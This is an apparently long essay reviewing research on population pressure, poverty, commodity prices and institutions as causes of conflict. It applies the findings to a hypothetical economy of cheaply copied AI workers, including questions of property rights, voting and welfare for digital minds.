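Acemoglu and colleagues scored about 2,400 municipalities by how well their temperatures suited the malaria parasite. By 1960 a municipality with an average score had gained about 12 per cent more people than one where malaria could not spread. They then counted the stories about protests that two national newspapers published during the 1960s. A 10 per cent larger population brought 1.3 more violent protests per 100,000 inhabitants over the decade, compared with an average of 2.3.

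About two thirds of the increase came from protests over land, water, mining and crops. The rest was small enough that it could be due to chance. Population growth also had a larger effect where drought had struck outside the harvest season, when crops need rain. Drought during the harvest, which doesn't harm crops, did not change the effect.

This is probably the best evidence that more people on the same land quarrel more over it, but it is weak evidence about war. A story counted as violent if its title or description contained a word such as "conflicto" or "desorden" (disorder), so some of these protests may have involved no force. Mexico also had no civil war in either the 1940s or the 1980s.

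### Drought and population in Africa

*Population Size and Civil Conflict Risk* (Brückner, 2010) covers sub-Saharan Africa, which the cross-country study had to leave out, using data on 37 countries from 1981 to 2004. Brückner used droughts as an instrument for population size, since they change it for reasons unrelated to politics. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, he found that a 5 per cent larger population raises the risk of civil conflict by about six percentage points.

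That is a huge effect. In a country growing by 2.5 per cent a year, the risk would rise six points every two years unless something else lowered it. Drought is also a doubtful instrument. It makes farmers poorer, which could give them a reason to fight, but it also leaves less in the fields to fight over. These two effects would distort the estimate in opposite directions.

*Climate Wars?* (Theisen, Holtermann and Buhaug, 2012) tested the idea that drought leads to civil war mainly when it hits farming people whom the government has shut out of politics. It divided Africa into a grid, matched local weather records to the places where civil wars had begun since independence, and found little evidence for the idea. Civil war was more likely to begin near international borders, in areas with high infant mortality, and in areas where the local population had no political voice.

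Theisen and colleagues found that wars were more likely to start in places where many people lived close together, which gives some support to the Malthusian view. But rebels may simply find more recruits and more to capture in a crowded district.

The two African studies are hard to reconcile. Droughts presumably reduce a population through deaths and migration. If so, Brückner's positive estimate implies that conflict becomes less likely after a drought, other things being equal, but Theisen and colleagues found hardly any connection between drought and conflict. The studies did measure different things, since a conflict can continue for years without a new war starting.

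### Land, forests and water

According to Acemoglu and colleagues' summary, Hauge and Ellingsen (1998) found that deforestation, worn-out land and scarce fresh water all raised the risk of armed conflict within countries between 1980 and 1992, both alone and together with dense population. The increase was mostly in small conflicts, and economic and political conditions mattered more.

Urdal (2005), in *People vs. Malthus*, tested two opposite ideas on data from 1950 to 2000. The first is that population pressure on land and water leads to small civil wars. The second is that crowding pushes farmers to improve their methods, which makes a country richer and more peaceful in the long run. In England, for example, land-saving techniques spread faster when the country was crowded.

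Urdal found that countries with fast population growth, fast-growing cities or many refugees faced no greater risk of internal conflict. Countries short of potential cropland may even have been a little safer. The risk rose somewhat where scarce land and rapid growth came together, especially in the 1970s, but he found little robust evidence that population pressure either raised or lowered it. He saw no strong security case for slowing the world's population growth.

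The combination is what the land model would lead one to expect, but Urdal's result is too weak to count as a confirmation.

### Wars between states

Rent would pay for armies in the AI economy described earlier, so it matters whether population pressure makes states attack one another. Quincy Wright, who studied the causes of war at length, concluded in 1955 that population pressure may force a government to do something but never makes war necessary. *Demography, Democracy and Disputes* (Cranmer and Siverson, 2007) describes how little progress researchers had made since then.

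One well-known theory, by Choucri and North, holds that a state whose population and technology outgrow its resources looks abroad for more, usually by trading and sometimes by force. They traced this "lateral pressure" in the great powers before the First World War, but they chose countries they already knew had fought. They left out Spain, Sweden and the United States, which did not join the war at its outbreak, so their study could not show whether other countries under the same pressure had stayed at peace.

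Tir and Diehl avoided this mistake by including many states from 1930 to 1989, whether they had fought or not. They measured each state's population growth over the previous ten years and whether it then took part in a militarised dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of force against another state. Average growth raised the probability of a dispute by about seven per cent, and nearly all of the effect came from smaller states. Great powers have so many other reasons for disputes that the effect of population growth may be hard to detect.

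Population growth has a modest effect on taking part in disputes. The data showed no link between growth and starting a dispute or letting one escalate, and none between population density and conflict. Many of the disputes in the data were threats that the other side ignored.

Cranmer and Siverson extended the period back to 1816 and counted only the 1,227 disputes that a state had started and that involved at least a show of force. They tested every delay from one to twenty years between population growth and conflict. Their results supported their expectation that growth matters most in small democracies, where leaders depend on voters and have to provide for a growing population. They also expected conflict where the population rose while energy use fell, which they took as a sign that resources were running short.

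Their energy figures were poor. Somalia's recorded energy consumption, for example, jumps from 2 to 943 between 1967 and 1970, and they had to drop many cases like it. They also used few control variables, which makes it hard to rule out other explanations. Acemoglu and colleagues found no effect of population growth on wars with other countries. The evidence linking population pressure to wars of conquest is therefore thinner than the evidence linking it to civil war.

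### Older societies and Easter Island

For societies without written records, the evidence comes from bones. In central California, archaeologists led by Mark Allen compared injuries on thousands of skeletons, most of them several centuries old, with how much plant growth each area could support. Wounds from arrows and blades were more common where the land was poor, but blows to the skull were not. This suggests that scarcity encouraged some kinds of killing among hunter-gatherers, but living on poor land is not the same as having a growing population.

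Agrarian states fit Malthus's own account more closely. Peter Turchin and Andrey Korotayev compared population with internal warfare in early modern England, the Roman Empire, and China under the Han and Tang dynasties. Both rose and fell in long cycles, with war peaking after population. Fighting then reduced the population, much as in Maxwell and Reuveny's model of a renewable resource. Because of the delay, comparing population and war in the same year could easily show no connection.

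Easter Island is the example most people know. In the usual story, the islanders multiplied, cut down their trees and fought one another until their numbers collapsed in the 1600s, before any European had landed. In 2024, geneticists sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders from the past few centuries. A collapse would have left a mark in their DNA, but the geneticists found none. The population seems to have kept growing until the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raids and disease destroyed most of it.

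The fifteen genomes show that fighting did not cause a population crash, but they can't show whether the islanders fought. The logic of Grossman and Mendoza's model holds without the older story of collapse, but the island is no longer an example of scarcity bringing down a society.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because studies compare different things. Large countries tend to have more civil wars than small ones, partly because they have more people to fight and die. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that in Fearon and Laitin's study of civil war, the link with population disappears when each country is compared only with itself over time. Population growth is a better test than population size, but comparing countries by growth still groups crowded countries with empty ones, and countries that are getting richer with those that are not.

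Urdal later found that countries with unusually many young people had more armed conflict, terrorism and rioting. Fast-growing countries could therefore seem violent because their populations are young, not because they are growing. That explanation would not apply to AI copies, which do not go through adolescence. However, when Acemoglu and colleagues included the share of people aged 15 to 34 in their calculation, it did not raise the risk of conflict, and the effect of total population stayed about the same.

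In the cross-country study, the effect also varies by period. It is weak if the data stop in 1960 or 1970, strongest for the 1980s, and only about half as large for the 2000s. It was larger in countries where American or Soviet intelligence services had intervened during the Cold War. Population pressure may have given people in many places a motive to fight, and outsiders may have given some of them the money and weapons to do it. This would fit the earlier point that poor people seldom have much to spend on force.

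Recent work on climate puts more weight on government. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's research review *Climate and Conflict* (2025) reports that crop failures and stalled growth can encourage rebellion and weaken the state, but that strong institutions reduce the danger. Researchers disagree about how much the resulting migration contributes to conflict. Some blame it for wars as large as Syria's, while others think it mostly sharpens existing tensions and leads to protests.

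The delays in the human record are a poor guide to AI workers. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that scarcity takes time to build up after a population starts to grow, presumably in part because children don't need land or jobs until they grow up. A copy needs chips and power as soon as it starts running. The populations in their study took about 40 years to double, whereas the number of AI workers might double within a year. If crowding causes conflict, a government would have far less time to respond. But crowding would also require hardware and energy supplies to fall behind demand much faster than farmland ever did.

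## What income, prices and abundance have done to conflict

Crowding matters to the Malthusian argument mainly because it makes people poor, and economists have studied poverty and war more closely than crowding and war. Blattman and Miguel (2010) survey this work in *Civil War* and find that low income per person and slow growth are among the most reliable predictors of civil war. Countries near the bottom of the world income distribution have had several times as many civil wars as countries in the top quarter.

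Poverty may not be the cause, however. As with population, war itself does damage, and a bad government can cause both poverty and war. Slow growth can also come before a war without causing it, because investors who expect the war may pull out years before it starts.

Researchers also disagree about how poverty would lead to war. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler argue that young men with poor prospects give up little by joining a rebellion. James Fearon and David Laitin argue that a poor country has a weak army and few roads, so rebels are hard to defeat. Blattman and Miguel think the data in these studies can't distinguish the two explanations, because income per person could reflect either what recruits would otherwise earn or how strong the state is.

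In a Malthusian AI economy the workers would be very poor, but a government that taxed the rent would be rich. Such an economy looks dangerous if wars happen because recruits are poor, and much less dangerous if they happen because governments are poor.

### Dry years in Africa

*Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) uses rainfall in 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999 to isolate changes in income that politics did not cause. Farmers in these countries irrigate very little land, so a dry year makes the whole economy poorer. On average, a country had a civil conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in 27 per cent of those years. When growth fell by five percentage points, the chance of conflict in the following year rose by more than 12 percentage points.

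The effect was about as large in the richer African countries as in the poorer ones, and a country's income level did not robustly predict conflict. This suggests that a sudden loss of income matters more than constant poverty. In a settled Malthusian economy, pay would be low all the time.

Later work has weakened the rainfall result. Antonio Ciccone objected that the study measured the change in rain from one year to the next. If a place that usually gets 1,000 millimetres gets 1,400 one year and 1,000 the next, the study records a 29 per cent drop, although the second harvest may be normal. Satyanath and Miguel (2011), in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that the result also holds for the level of rainfall, but they found that rain predicted economic growth less well after 2000. *Estimating the Effect of Transitory Economic Shocks on Civil Conflict* isolates temporary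 losses of income and concludes that they may even lower the risk of conflict. Since Theisen and colleagues also found hardly any link between drought and civil war, rainfall is weak support for the idea that poverty causes war.

Even if the result held, it could not show which explanation is right, because a drought reduces both farmers' work and the government's tax revenue.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

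World prices allow a sharper test, because the income from some goods goes mostly to workers and the income from others goes mostly to whoever controls the resource. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, followed more than 950 Colombian municipalities from 1988 to 2005, during a civil war between left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government. Coffee takes a lot of labour to grow, while oil employs few people but brings in a great deal of money.

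The price of coffee fell by 68 per cent between 1997 and 2003. Compared with places that grew none, the average Colombian coffee-growing municipality had 18 per cent more guerrilla attacks, 31 per cent more paramilitary attacks and 14 per cent more war deaths. Wages and working hours fell most where farmers grew the most coffee. Dube and Vargas conclude that the price fall reduced the income people gave up by fighting.

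The price of oil rose by 137 per cent between 1998 and 2005, and this time the higher price led to more violence. Compared with municipalities without oil, paramilitary attacks rose by 14 per cent more in the average oil-producing municipality. Local governments there collected more in royalties, and armed groups kidnapped more politicians and local leaders. Dube and Vargas call this the rapacity effect, meaning that groups fight more when there is more wealth to seize.

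The same split appeared in other exports. Violence rose when sugar, bananas, palm oil or tobacco got cheaper, and when coal or gold got more expensive. Satellite images showed that ruined coffee farmers had not switched to coca, the raw material of cocaine. Such a switch could have caused the violence instead.

A 2008 draft of Dube and Vargas's *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* describes how armed groups profited from oil. Paramilitaries drilled so many holes in the main pipeline that people called it the flute. The mayors of six oil towns gave one group control of more than half of their towns' budgets. The armed groups spent some of their money on recruits. The paramilitaries reportedly paid more than the legal minimum wage, and guerrilla fighters who got no salary were given food and clothing.

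This study is the best evidence that the prize and the opportunity cost affect conflict separately. But Colombia had been at war since the 1960s, and its armed groups already had weapons and commanders. The study shows what makes an existing war worse, which may differ from what starts one.

### Growers and buyers of food

A rise in the price of food makes farmers richer and everyone who buys food poorer. In *The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa*, McGuirk and Burke (2017) used this difference to compare people in the same country at the same time. They divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometres across and matched the crops grown in each square to world prices and to where violence occurred.

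One study separated battles for territory between organised armed groups from riots and attacks on civilians, which it treated as attempts to take goods. In map squares where food is grown, a typical rise in food prices (one standard deviation) lowered the chance of battles by about 15 per cent, because farming paid better and people had more to lose by leaving it to fight. In squares without crops, higher prices made battles last longer, although this result was less certain.

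When crop prices rose, riots and attacks on civilians increased by 17 per cent in food-growing areas. The harvest was worth more, and people who had to buy food could afford less of it. McGuirk and Burke found no such increase where farmers grew cash crops, whose price doesn't affect what people pay for food. In surveys of more than 65,000 people in 19 countries, commercial farmers in food-growing areas were also more likely to report theft and violence after prices had risen.

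McGuirk and Burke estimate that when food prices rose sharply between 2004 and 2008, the effect on growers lowered the chance of battles by 13 per cent, while the effect on buyers raised it by 19 per cent. In data on whole countries, these effects would mostly cancel out, leaving only a small rise. Both occurred under the same governments in the same years, so a weak state can't be the whole explanation, and the earnings of poor people seem to matter in their own right.

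An AI economy could put many people in the position of the food buyers. If data centres and power plants bid up the price of land and energy, food would get more expensive while AI pushed down human wages.

### Short-lived and lasting poverty

McGuirk and Burke's explanation of the battles applies only to temporary price changes. Suppose a group's harvest is worth 100 a year, attacking its neighbours would lose it 40 per cent of one harvest, and its chance of winning their land is worth 35 over the coming decades. The group would lose 40 to gain 35, so it doesn't attack.

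If crop prices halve for one year, the attack costs only 20. The land keeps its value because prices will recover, so the group now expects to gain from war. If prices halve for good, the attack still costs 20, but the land is worth half as much, and the chance of winning it is worth only 17.5. The group again chooses not to attack, although it is poorer than before.

Permanently low pay in a settled Malthusian economy would not encourage war in this way unless the prize were also larger. That happens only if the owners of the fixed factor take a growing share of income, as in the land model.

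A temporary glut of AI agents would look more like the bad year. Owners who had built too many data centres could earn little from their agents for a while, so they would give up almost no income by using idle agents against a rival. A good energy site would still be worth a lot in the long run. This is an inference from a model of African farming, and no study has tested it on AI.

### Whole countries and their exports

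The evidence that price changes start wars is weaker. Bazzi and Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, tested changes in export prices across the developing world from 1957 to 2007. They found no effect on new conflicts, even from large price changes in high-risk countries. Rising prices made existing wars slightly shorter and less deadly. This contradicts the idea that a richer state is a more tempting prize, and fits the idea that it fights rebels better. In a 2011 draft with the same title, they argued that errors and a preference for publishing positive results had probably distorted the field.

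Ciccone (2020), in *International Commodity Prices and Civil War Outbreak*, reached a different answer with the same data. How much a fall in the price of copper hurts a country, for example, depends on how much copper it exports. Bazzi and Blattman let these export shares change over time, but Ciccone held them fixed, because war or the fear of war can change what a country exports, and because records for poor countries have many gaps.

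With fixed export shares, a 10 per cent fall in export prices raises the risk of civil war in sub-Saharan Africa by a total of about two percentage points over three years. With changing shares, the estimate is about 1.4 points and not quite statistically significant. The two results are closer than the opposing conclusions suggest. Ciccone's estimates are also less certain for the whole developing world over the full fifty years.

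Ciccone found the effect in farm, forest and fishery products but no clear effect in minerals and oil, which supports the Colombian result for coffee but not the one for oil. Other studies find an effect for minerals. McGuirk and Burke report that Berman and colleagues found that higher mineral prices increased conflict around African mines, and that groups that captured a mine could then pay for attacks elsewhere.

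*Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Poliscidata), a meta-analysis of many such studies by Aaron Rudkin and others, also finds both patterns. Conflict becomes more likely when prices rise for oil and for minerals that people can dig up and carry off by hand. But the one study in it that tested whether falling farm prices start full civil wars found little sign that they do. Falling pay and larger prizes therefore seem to intensify conflict where armed groups already exist, but it is much less certain that they can start a war where there are none.

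### Growth, weapons and land

These studies follow prices over a few years. Over a century or more, growth also changes how deadly wars are. Lagerlöf (2006), in *War and genocide*, tries to explain why deaths in wars and genocides rose until about the middle of the twentieth century and then fell, although the world grew richer throughout.

He starts from Grossman and Mendoza's idea that people compete for food in order to survive. Parents in his model divide their time between caring for their children and competing for food. In a large population, this comes to roughly:

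share of time spent competing = subsistence ÷ food per person

In Lagerlöf's model, people with twice the subsistence amount spend half their time competing, and people with ten times the subsistence amount spend a tenth. Lagerlöf assumes that war becomes more likely as the share of time spent competing rises, and that better technology makes war kill more people.

For illustration, suppose the chance of war in each generation is the square of the share, and a war kills a fraction of people equal to 0.6 × A ÷ (1,000 + A). A is the number of people the total food supply could keep alive, and it rises with technology.

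| Total food (A) | People | Chance of war | Killed if war comes | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 64% | 5% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 36% | 30% | 11% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 59% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 80,000 | 64% | 59% | 38% |

In the first three rows, wars become rarer and deadlier as the economy grows. Expected deaths rise and then fall, the pattern Lagerlöf wants to explain.

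The last row has the same technology as the third but eight times as many people, who are as poor as those in the first row. A Malthusian AI economy would look like this, very rich in total but poor per worker, and it is by far the most dangerous case in the table.

People in the model escape this outcome because each parent has a fixed number of children, so technology eventually grows faster than the population. If the population grows by half each generation, then with one plausible choice of Lagerlöf's other numbers, technology grows by 84 per cent and food per person keeps rising. AI copies have no such limit, because owners can start as many as the extra output will support.

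Still, the last row depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI. Lagerlöf assumes that competition between individuals turns into war. The workers in his model compete because they fear starving, but an AI worker may not care whether it keeps running. If people decide when to fight, their own food supply matters, not the AI workers' resources, and people might have plenty of food.

In *From Malthusian War to Solowian Peace* (2010), Lagerlöf explains the decline of war differently, using a model in which two countries can take land from each other, but doing so destroys capital and kills people. Each can produce in an old way that needs land or in a modern way that doesn't. As production shifts to the modern way, land is less worth fighting for and war declines. He thinks this roughly matches the fall in wars between the great powers in the nineteenth century.

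The shift can bring more war for a time if governments value output from the land more than modern output. This is probably because such governments care little about losing factories in a war, although the factories help them wage it.

AI could partly reverse this shift. Modern economies depend heavily on skill, which a conqueror can't easily take. If AI made skill cheap and energy sites scarce, territory could again become a large part of a country's wealth. A government that thought mainly about territory might then accept losing data centres to gain a river or a gas field.

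### Rich in total, poor per worker

Almost all of this evidence comes from places where both total output and pay are low. The closest human parallel to a Malthusian AI economy is a Colombian oil town, where a lot of money flows through but residents earn little.

Studies of oil and mines measure how total wealth affects conflict, and studies of coffee and food growers measure how the income of the poorest affects it. Comparisons of national income can't separate the two effects, because in the countries where wars happen the people and the government are usually both poor. In an AI economy, income per person could be enormous if only humans, not AI workers, are counted. The national comparisons would then predict peace, but they include no country where nearly all the income goes to the owners of machines and energy.

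The oil and mine studies suggest that a large, easily captured income attracts violence, at least where armed groups already exist. But in Bazzi and Blattman's results, more state revenue seemed, if anything, to help governments end wars. A rich AI economy might therefore have a very strong state and still have fights over energy sites in places the state controls poorly.

The coffee result could apply to AI even if no AI agent wanted to fight. Colombia's armed groups had to offer recruits a better living than coffee farms did, which became easier when coffee prices fell. If AI copies earn only their running cost, anyone with a model that will follow orders to attack a network can deploy attackers for about that price. Defenders can hire AI guards just as cheaply, so it isn't clear which side would gain.

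### Why development has not reliably brought peace

If poverty caused war in any simple way, war should have become rarer as the world grew richer. Rohner and Thoenig (2021), in *The Elusive Peace Dividend of Development Policy*, count 54 armed conflicts in 2019, more than in any other year since 1946. They explain part of the puzzle with a small model. Two equally strong groups each divide their time between paid work and fighting over a prize, and each ends up spending:

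share of time spent fighting = prize ÷ (4 × pay)

Whether development brings peace depends on how it changes two things: what a whole group could earn if it spent all its time working, and the value of what it could win by fighting. Development brings peace if potential earnings grow faster, and more fighting if the prize does.

In the earlier example, 625,000 copies earn $2 an hour and landowners collect $1.25 million an hour in rent. Suppose two owners, each with half the copies, fight over that rent. For a given prize, each gives up the same amount of pay however low the wage is, as in Eggert and Kolmar's case of rivals with secure incomes. Here that amount is a quarter of the rent, or $312,500 an hour. That is the pay of 156,250 copies, so half of all copies would be fighting. If the running cost falls to 50 cents an hour, there are 10 million copies and the rent is $5 million an hour.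 Half the copies would still be fighting, but that is now 5 million instead of 312,500. (The model ignores the rent lost when so many copies stop working.) Cheap copying could therefore make conflicts much larger without increasing the share of the economy's work that goes into them.

Rohner and Thoenig use the formula to explain why some aid backfires. Adding $1 million to the prize leads equally strong groups to waste half of it on extra fighting. Adding it to pay instead wastes nothing and reduces the fighting. They cite a controversial study by Nunn and Qian, which found that American food aid may increase civil conflict in countries that receive it, probably because armed groups steal it. The effect did not appear in countries without a recent civil conflict. In the Philippines, insurgents attacked a large development project, apparently because its success would have reduced their support.

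Programmes that raise what people can earn have done better at reducing violence. Indonesia built thousands of schools in the 1970s, and Rohner and Saia found that 1.25 extra schools per 1,000 children lowered the risk of conflict by a quarter. In Switzerland, asylum seekers who had lived through civil war or mass killing as children were more likely than others to commit violent crimes, but the difference almost vanished among those allowed to work.

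Money by itself has a weaker record of reducing violence. In Liberia, researchers gave criminally active men, including former fighters, a $200 grant, a course of therapy, or both. The effects of either one alone faded, but the men who received therapy and then cash committed far less crime and violence for at least a year.

War and poverty can also trap a country, because each makes the other worse. Rohner and Thoenig cite an estimate that the average civil war permanently lowers a country's output by 18 per cent. Buildings are usually quick to replace, and most Japanese cities regained their place in the national ranking within about 15 years of the Second World War. The effects of lost schooling and broken trust last much longer. An AI economy might recover faster, because its workers' skills would survive in backups. This would make the cycle easier to escape, but it would also make war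 less damaging to whoever started it.

Schools and jobs have the best record of reducing violence, and they do it by raising what people earn. In a Malthusian AI economy, neither would help much if a copy could do the same work for its running cost. Raising the pay of AI workers wouldn't last either, because owners would start more copies. Governments would have to support people mainly through transfers, which in Rohner and Thoenig's model add to the prize for fighting. How much they add depends on how easily somebody can steal them. A militia can hijack a convoy of grain more easily than it can empty a million bank accounts, but whoever captures the government can redirect the payments.

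## Property rights, institutions and binding deals

A fight over government payments, land or energy sites destroys part of what the sides want, so both would do better to agree on a split in advance. Suppose two groups have an even chance of winning a resource worth $100 million, and war would cost each $20 million. Each can expect $30 million from war, so both do better with any split that gives each more than that. Poverty and a large prize may explain why a group threatens war, but they don't explain why it would reject an even split of $50 million each.

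### Why deals fail

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, finds two good explanations. One is that leaders can't convincingly share what they know about their own strength. Before the war of 1904, Japan repeatedly offered Russia a compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Tsar and his advisers refused because they thought Japan was too weak to dare attack. Japan's leaders knew how much their army had improved, but the Russians had no reason to take their word for it, and proving it would have given away the plan of attack.

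The other explanation is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but can't make their promises binding. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. With nobody to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep it.

Suppose the side that strikes first wins 70 per cent of the time, and each side's losses from war equal 15 per cent of the prize. Neither side will keep the peace for less than 55 per cent of the prize, and they can't both have 55 per cent. If striking first wins only 60 per cent of the time, each side will settle for 45 per cent and a deal is possible. Fearon doubts that this problem has caused many wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until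 then. He thinks a first-strike advantage mostly makes other disputes harder to settle.

A promise can also fail because one side is getting stronger. Suppose two states want a site that yields 1 unit of income a year. Both value each year's income at 95 per cent of the previous year's, so owning the site for good is worth 20. The declining state would win a war 80 per cent of the time now but 40 per cent from next year on, and war would cost it 2.

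- Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 20 − 2 = 14.
- Fighting next year would be worth 0.4 × 20 − 2 = 6, so the rising state will then offer no more than that.
- Even if the rising state gives up all of this year's income, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.95 × 6 = 6.7.

The declining state attacks. The rising state would gladly promise it more, but nobody could make it keep the promise a year later.

Cheap copying could shift power quickly, because a country can put new agents to work as soon as it has the chips to run them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Chips are also hard to bargain over, because whoever receives them becomes stronger and can demand more. Fearon sees a similar difficulty with strategic territory.

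### Promises that expire

Acemoglu and colleagues add a commitment problem to their model of landless and landowning groups. Each year, a group has only some chance of being able to start a war. The owners can pay cash but can't hand over land, and a war settles ownership permanently.

In the crowded economy with nine million workers, war would bring the landless group about 0.21 a year after subtracting its lost pay. If the gain and the damage are both permanent, this gain is worth about 4.1 today. If the group could attack in any year, the owners could keep the peace by paying it 0.21 a year out of their income of 1.71. They would prefer this to war, which would cut their expected income to 0.78.

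If this year is the landless group's only chance to attack, the owners can promise to pay every year, but they will have no reason to pay once the danger has passed. The group can rely only on this year's payment, and even the owners' whole income of 1.71 is far less than 4.1, so the group attacks. If the chance returns from time to time, the owners will have to pay again each time, so a group that is rarely dangerous is harder to buy off than one that is always dangerous. In this example, peace is possible if the group can attack in at least one year out of 13.

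People whose jobs AI is taking over may have a similar one-time chance. While firms and armies still need them, they can strike or rebel, so a government has good reason to promise them an income for life. But it may stop paying once AI does their work. Giving them shares in land, chips or power stations now would be safer than a promise, just as giving the landless group a fifth of the land removed its reason to attack. A later government could still confiscate the shares, but it would have to take something people already owned.

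### Institutions that share the revenue

A constitution can make a promise to share binding. In a model by Besley and Persson (2010), in *The Logic of Political Violence*, one group runs the government and another is in opposition. Whoever holds power collects revenue such as oil money or foreign aid, but the constitution obliges them to give the other group a share. If both groups get the same, nobody gains by fighting for power, however low wages are. If the split is unequal, the danger depends on

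revenue left after paying for public services ÷ wage

When this ratio is low, there is peace. When it is higher, the government represses its opponents, and when it is higher still, the opponents fight back and civil war begins.

Suppose a government took all the rent in the AI example and both sides fought with copies. If the running cost fell from $2 to 50 cents an hour, the ratio would rise from 625,000 to 10 million. If the rent were split equally instead, even this sixteenfold rise would give nobody a reason to fight.

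Besley and Persson tested the model on data from 1950 onwards, using events that change wages or revenue for reasons outside a country's politics, namely natural disasters and temporary seats on the United Nations Security Council, which tended to attract aid during the Cold War. They classed 26 countries as having strong institutions because their rulers had long faced firm limits on their power. Those countries were in civil war in 2.8 per cent of years, compared with 15 per cent for the rest.

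Among the 97 countries with some political violence in the period, a natural disaster raised the chance of violence in a given year by about four percentage points, from an average of 17 per cent. The effect appeared only where institutions were weak. Disasters did not clearly lower incomes, but they brought in aid, and 10 per cent more aid went with a rise of two percentage points in the chance of violence. This suggests that disasters increased violence more by bringing in aid than by making people poorer.

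The evidence from countries with strong institutions is weaker. They had so little violence that an effect would be hard to detect. Most of them are also rich, although the result held when Besley and Persson controlled for income. Besley and Persson also count South Africa among these countries, where apartheid denied most people the vote for much of the period. A country can limit its ruler's power and still exclude most of its workers, and AI workers without legal rights would be excluded in the same way.

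In Nigeria, Fetzer and Kyburz's *Cohesive Institutions and Political Violence* found that changes in the oil revenue shared with local governments were strongly linked to organised conflict where those governments were unelected. The link was much weaker once voters had elected them.

Good institutions may depend on economic conditions. Levine, Martinelli and Stoelinga (2021), in *Vote or Fight?*, point out that elections replace fighting only if the loser accepts the result. Using data since 1815, they estimate that $100 spent on soldiers does about $2,000 of damage, and they argue that the damage is worse in efficient economies. They find that countries far behind the world's most productive economies fight more and vote less, regardless of their absolute income. They therefore favor helping poor countries catch up economically over reforming their politics directly.

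If these estimates are right, countries that adopt AI early would have good reason to settle disputes by voting, while those left behind could become more violent even if they got richer. However, the estimates come from economies of human workers, who can't be restored from backups.

### When scarcity leads to fences

When a resource becomes more valuable, people sometimes establish clear ownership of it and sometimes fight over it. The economist Harold Demsetz observed that the Montagnais of Labrador began to recognise ownership of beaver ponds once the fur trade made beavers valuable. But the discovery of oil in Nigeria led to more conflict, and some observers blame the war in Darfur on a drought that made water more valuable.

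*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Boyce and Bruner, 2009) tries to explain the difference. In its model, people can grow corn, which their neighbours can steal. They can also buy guns, which protect their own corn and help them steal other people's, or pay towards shared security, which only protects. In an anarchy like Hirshleifer's, nobody pays for security.

A king can tax everyone and stop all theft, but he may then take the corn himself. William the Conqueror sometimes took back land he had granted and sold it to the highest bidder, and England's barons did not force King John to accept limits on his power to tax and confiscate until 1215. People can also agree to contribute to security before they decide how to use the rest of what they have. This works if the resource is productive enough for the number of people sharing it. With more people, each is more tempted to let others contribute.

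Boyce and Bruner give examples of both outcomes. Farmers along the canals of medieval Valencia took turns to use the water. Each farmer watched the one before him, since he could not start until that farmer's turn ended, and a council could punish waste. In the Slaughter oil field in Texas, over a hundred landowners could not agree to run the field as one. They formed 28 groups, which drilled 427 wells along their borders to stop oil from moving between them, at a cost of about 3 per cent of the field's estimated profits.

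In the California Gold Rush, by contrast, miners at first protected one another's claims, but this system collapsed when 40,000 people arrived in 1849, joining at most 10,000 miners already there. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because Boyce and Bruner chose them to fit it.

Cheap copying favours secure property by making scarce sites more valuable, but it also makes property harder to secure by adding claimants. The outcome depends on how many claimants decide independently. If 20 firms owned ten million copies, only those 20 firms would be making decisions, and they could police their borders much as the Texas groups did. If each copy looked after itself, the copies would be more like the miners of 1849.

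### Who would protect human property

Bostrom's and Hanson's forecasts of a peaceful Malthusian economy assume that people keep what they own. But if AI does nearly all the work, it will probably do most of the work of courts, police and armies too. Humans, a small minority, would then depend on copies to protect their property from other copies.

The dispute over whether this could last often starts from a world in which eight billion people do no useful work and eight trillion AIs do all of it. Pessimists think the AIs would not need violence, because they could vote for a land tax that humans could not afford. Hanson compares humans in such a world to pensioners, whom workers do not rob. Workers expect to retire themselves and would find it hard to organise against wealthy old people, but pessimists think AIs would not expect to retire and would soon overcome the difficulty of organising.

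Optimists reply that a group that takes property by vote sets a precedent for other groups to do the same. Suppose humans own 10 per cent of all wealth. Taking it would make the AIs 11 per cent richer, but this would be a bad bargain if the precedent created more than a 10 per cent chance that the AIs later lost everything. If humans owned only 0.01 per cent, a risk of just over one in 10,000 would deter the AIs. By this argument, humans would be safer with a small share of a very rich economy than with a large share, and Caplan would be right to worry about humans who own most of the wealth.

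But a law that took property only from biological humans would set little precedent for taking it from AIs. Human property would be safer if humans and AIs used the same legal and financial institutions, as Hanson hopes. The optimists' argument also requires the AIs to be unsure who will be strong in future, because a group with a secure majority would have little to fear.

### Votes and welfare for minds that copy themselves

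Shulman and Bostrom point out that familiar democratic principles could produce the same result without ill will. If digital minds have as good a claim to vote as humans and soon outnumber them, they would control taxes, public payments and the property system. Treating a group as lesser citizens has an ugly history, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether doing so to digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

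Public support raises the same difficulty. Suppose a country of 10 million people shares $200 billion a year equally, or $20,000 each. A copy that costs 50 cents an hour to run needs $4,380 a year. If copies could claim the payment too, starting more of them would be profitable until everyone's share had fallen to $4,380. By then about 36 million copies could outvote the people by more than three to one. Paying according to need would not protect the people, because the energy that keeps one human alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year.

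Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what rules we would accept if humans could copy themselves. Voters would probably not let anyone win an election by making the most clones, so a person might have to share one vote with all their copies. Someone who made 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, and so would each copy. People would have no reason to copy themselves for votes, but officials would have to know who each copy came from and decide how much a copy must change to deserve its own vote.

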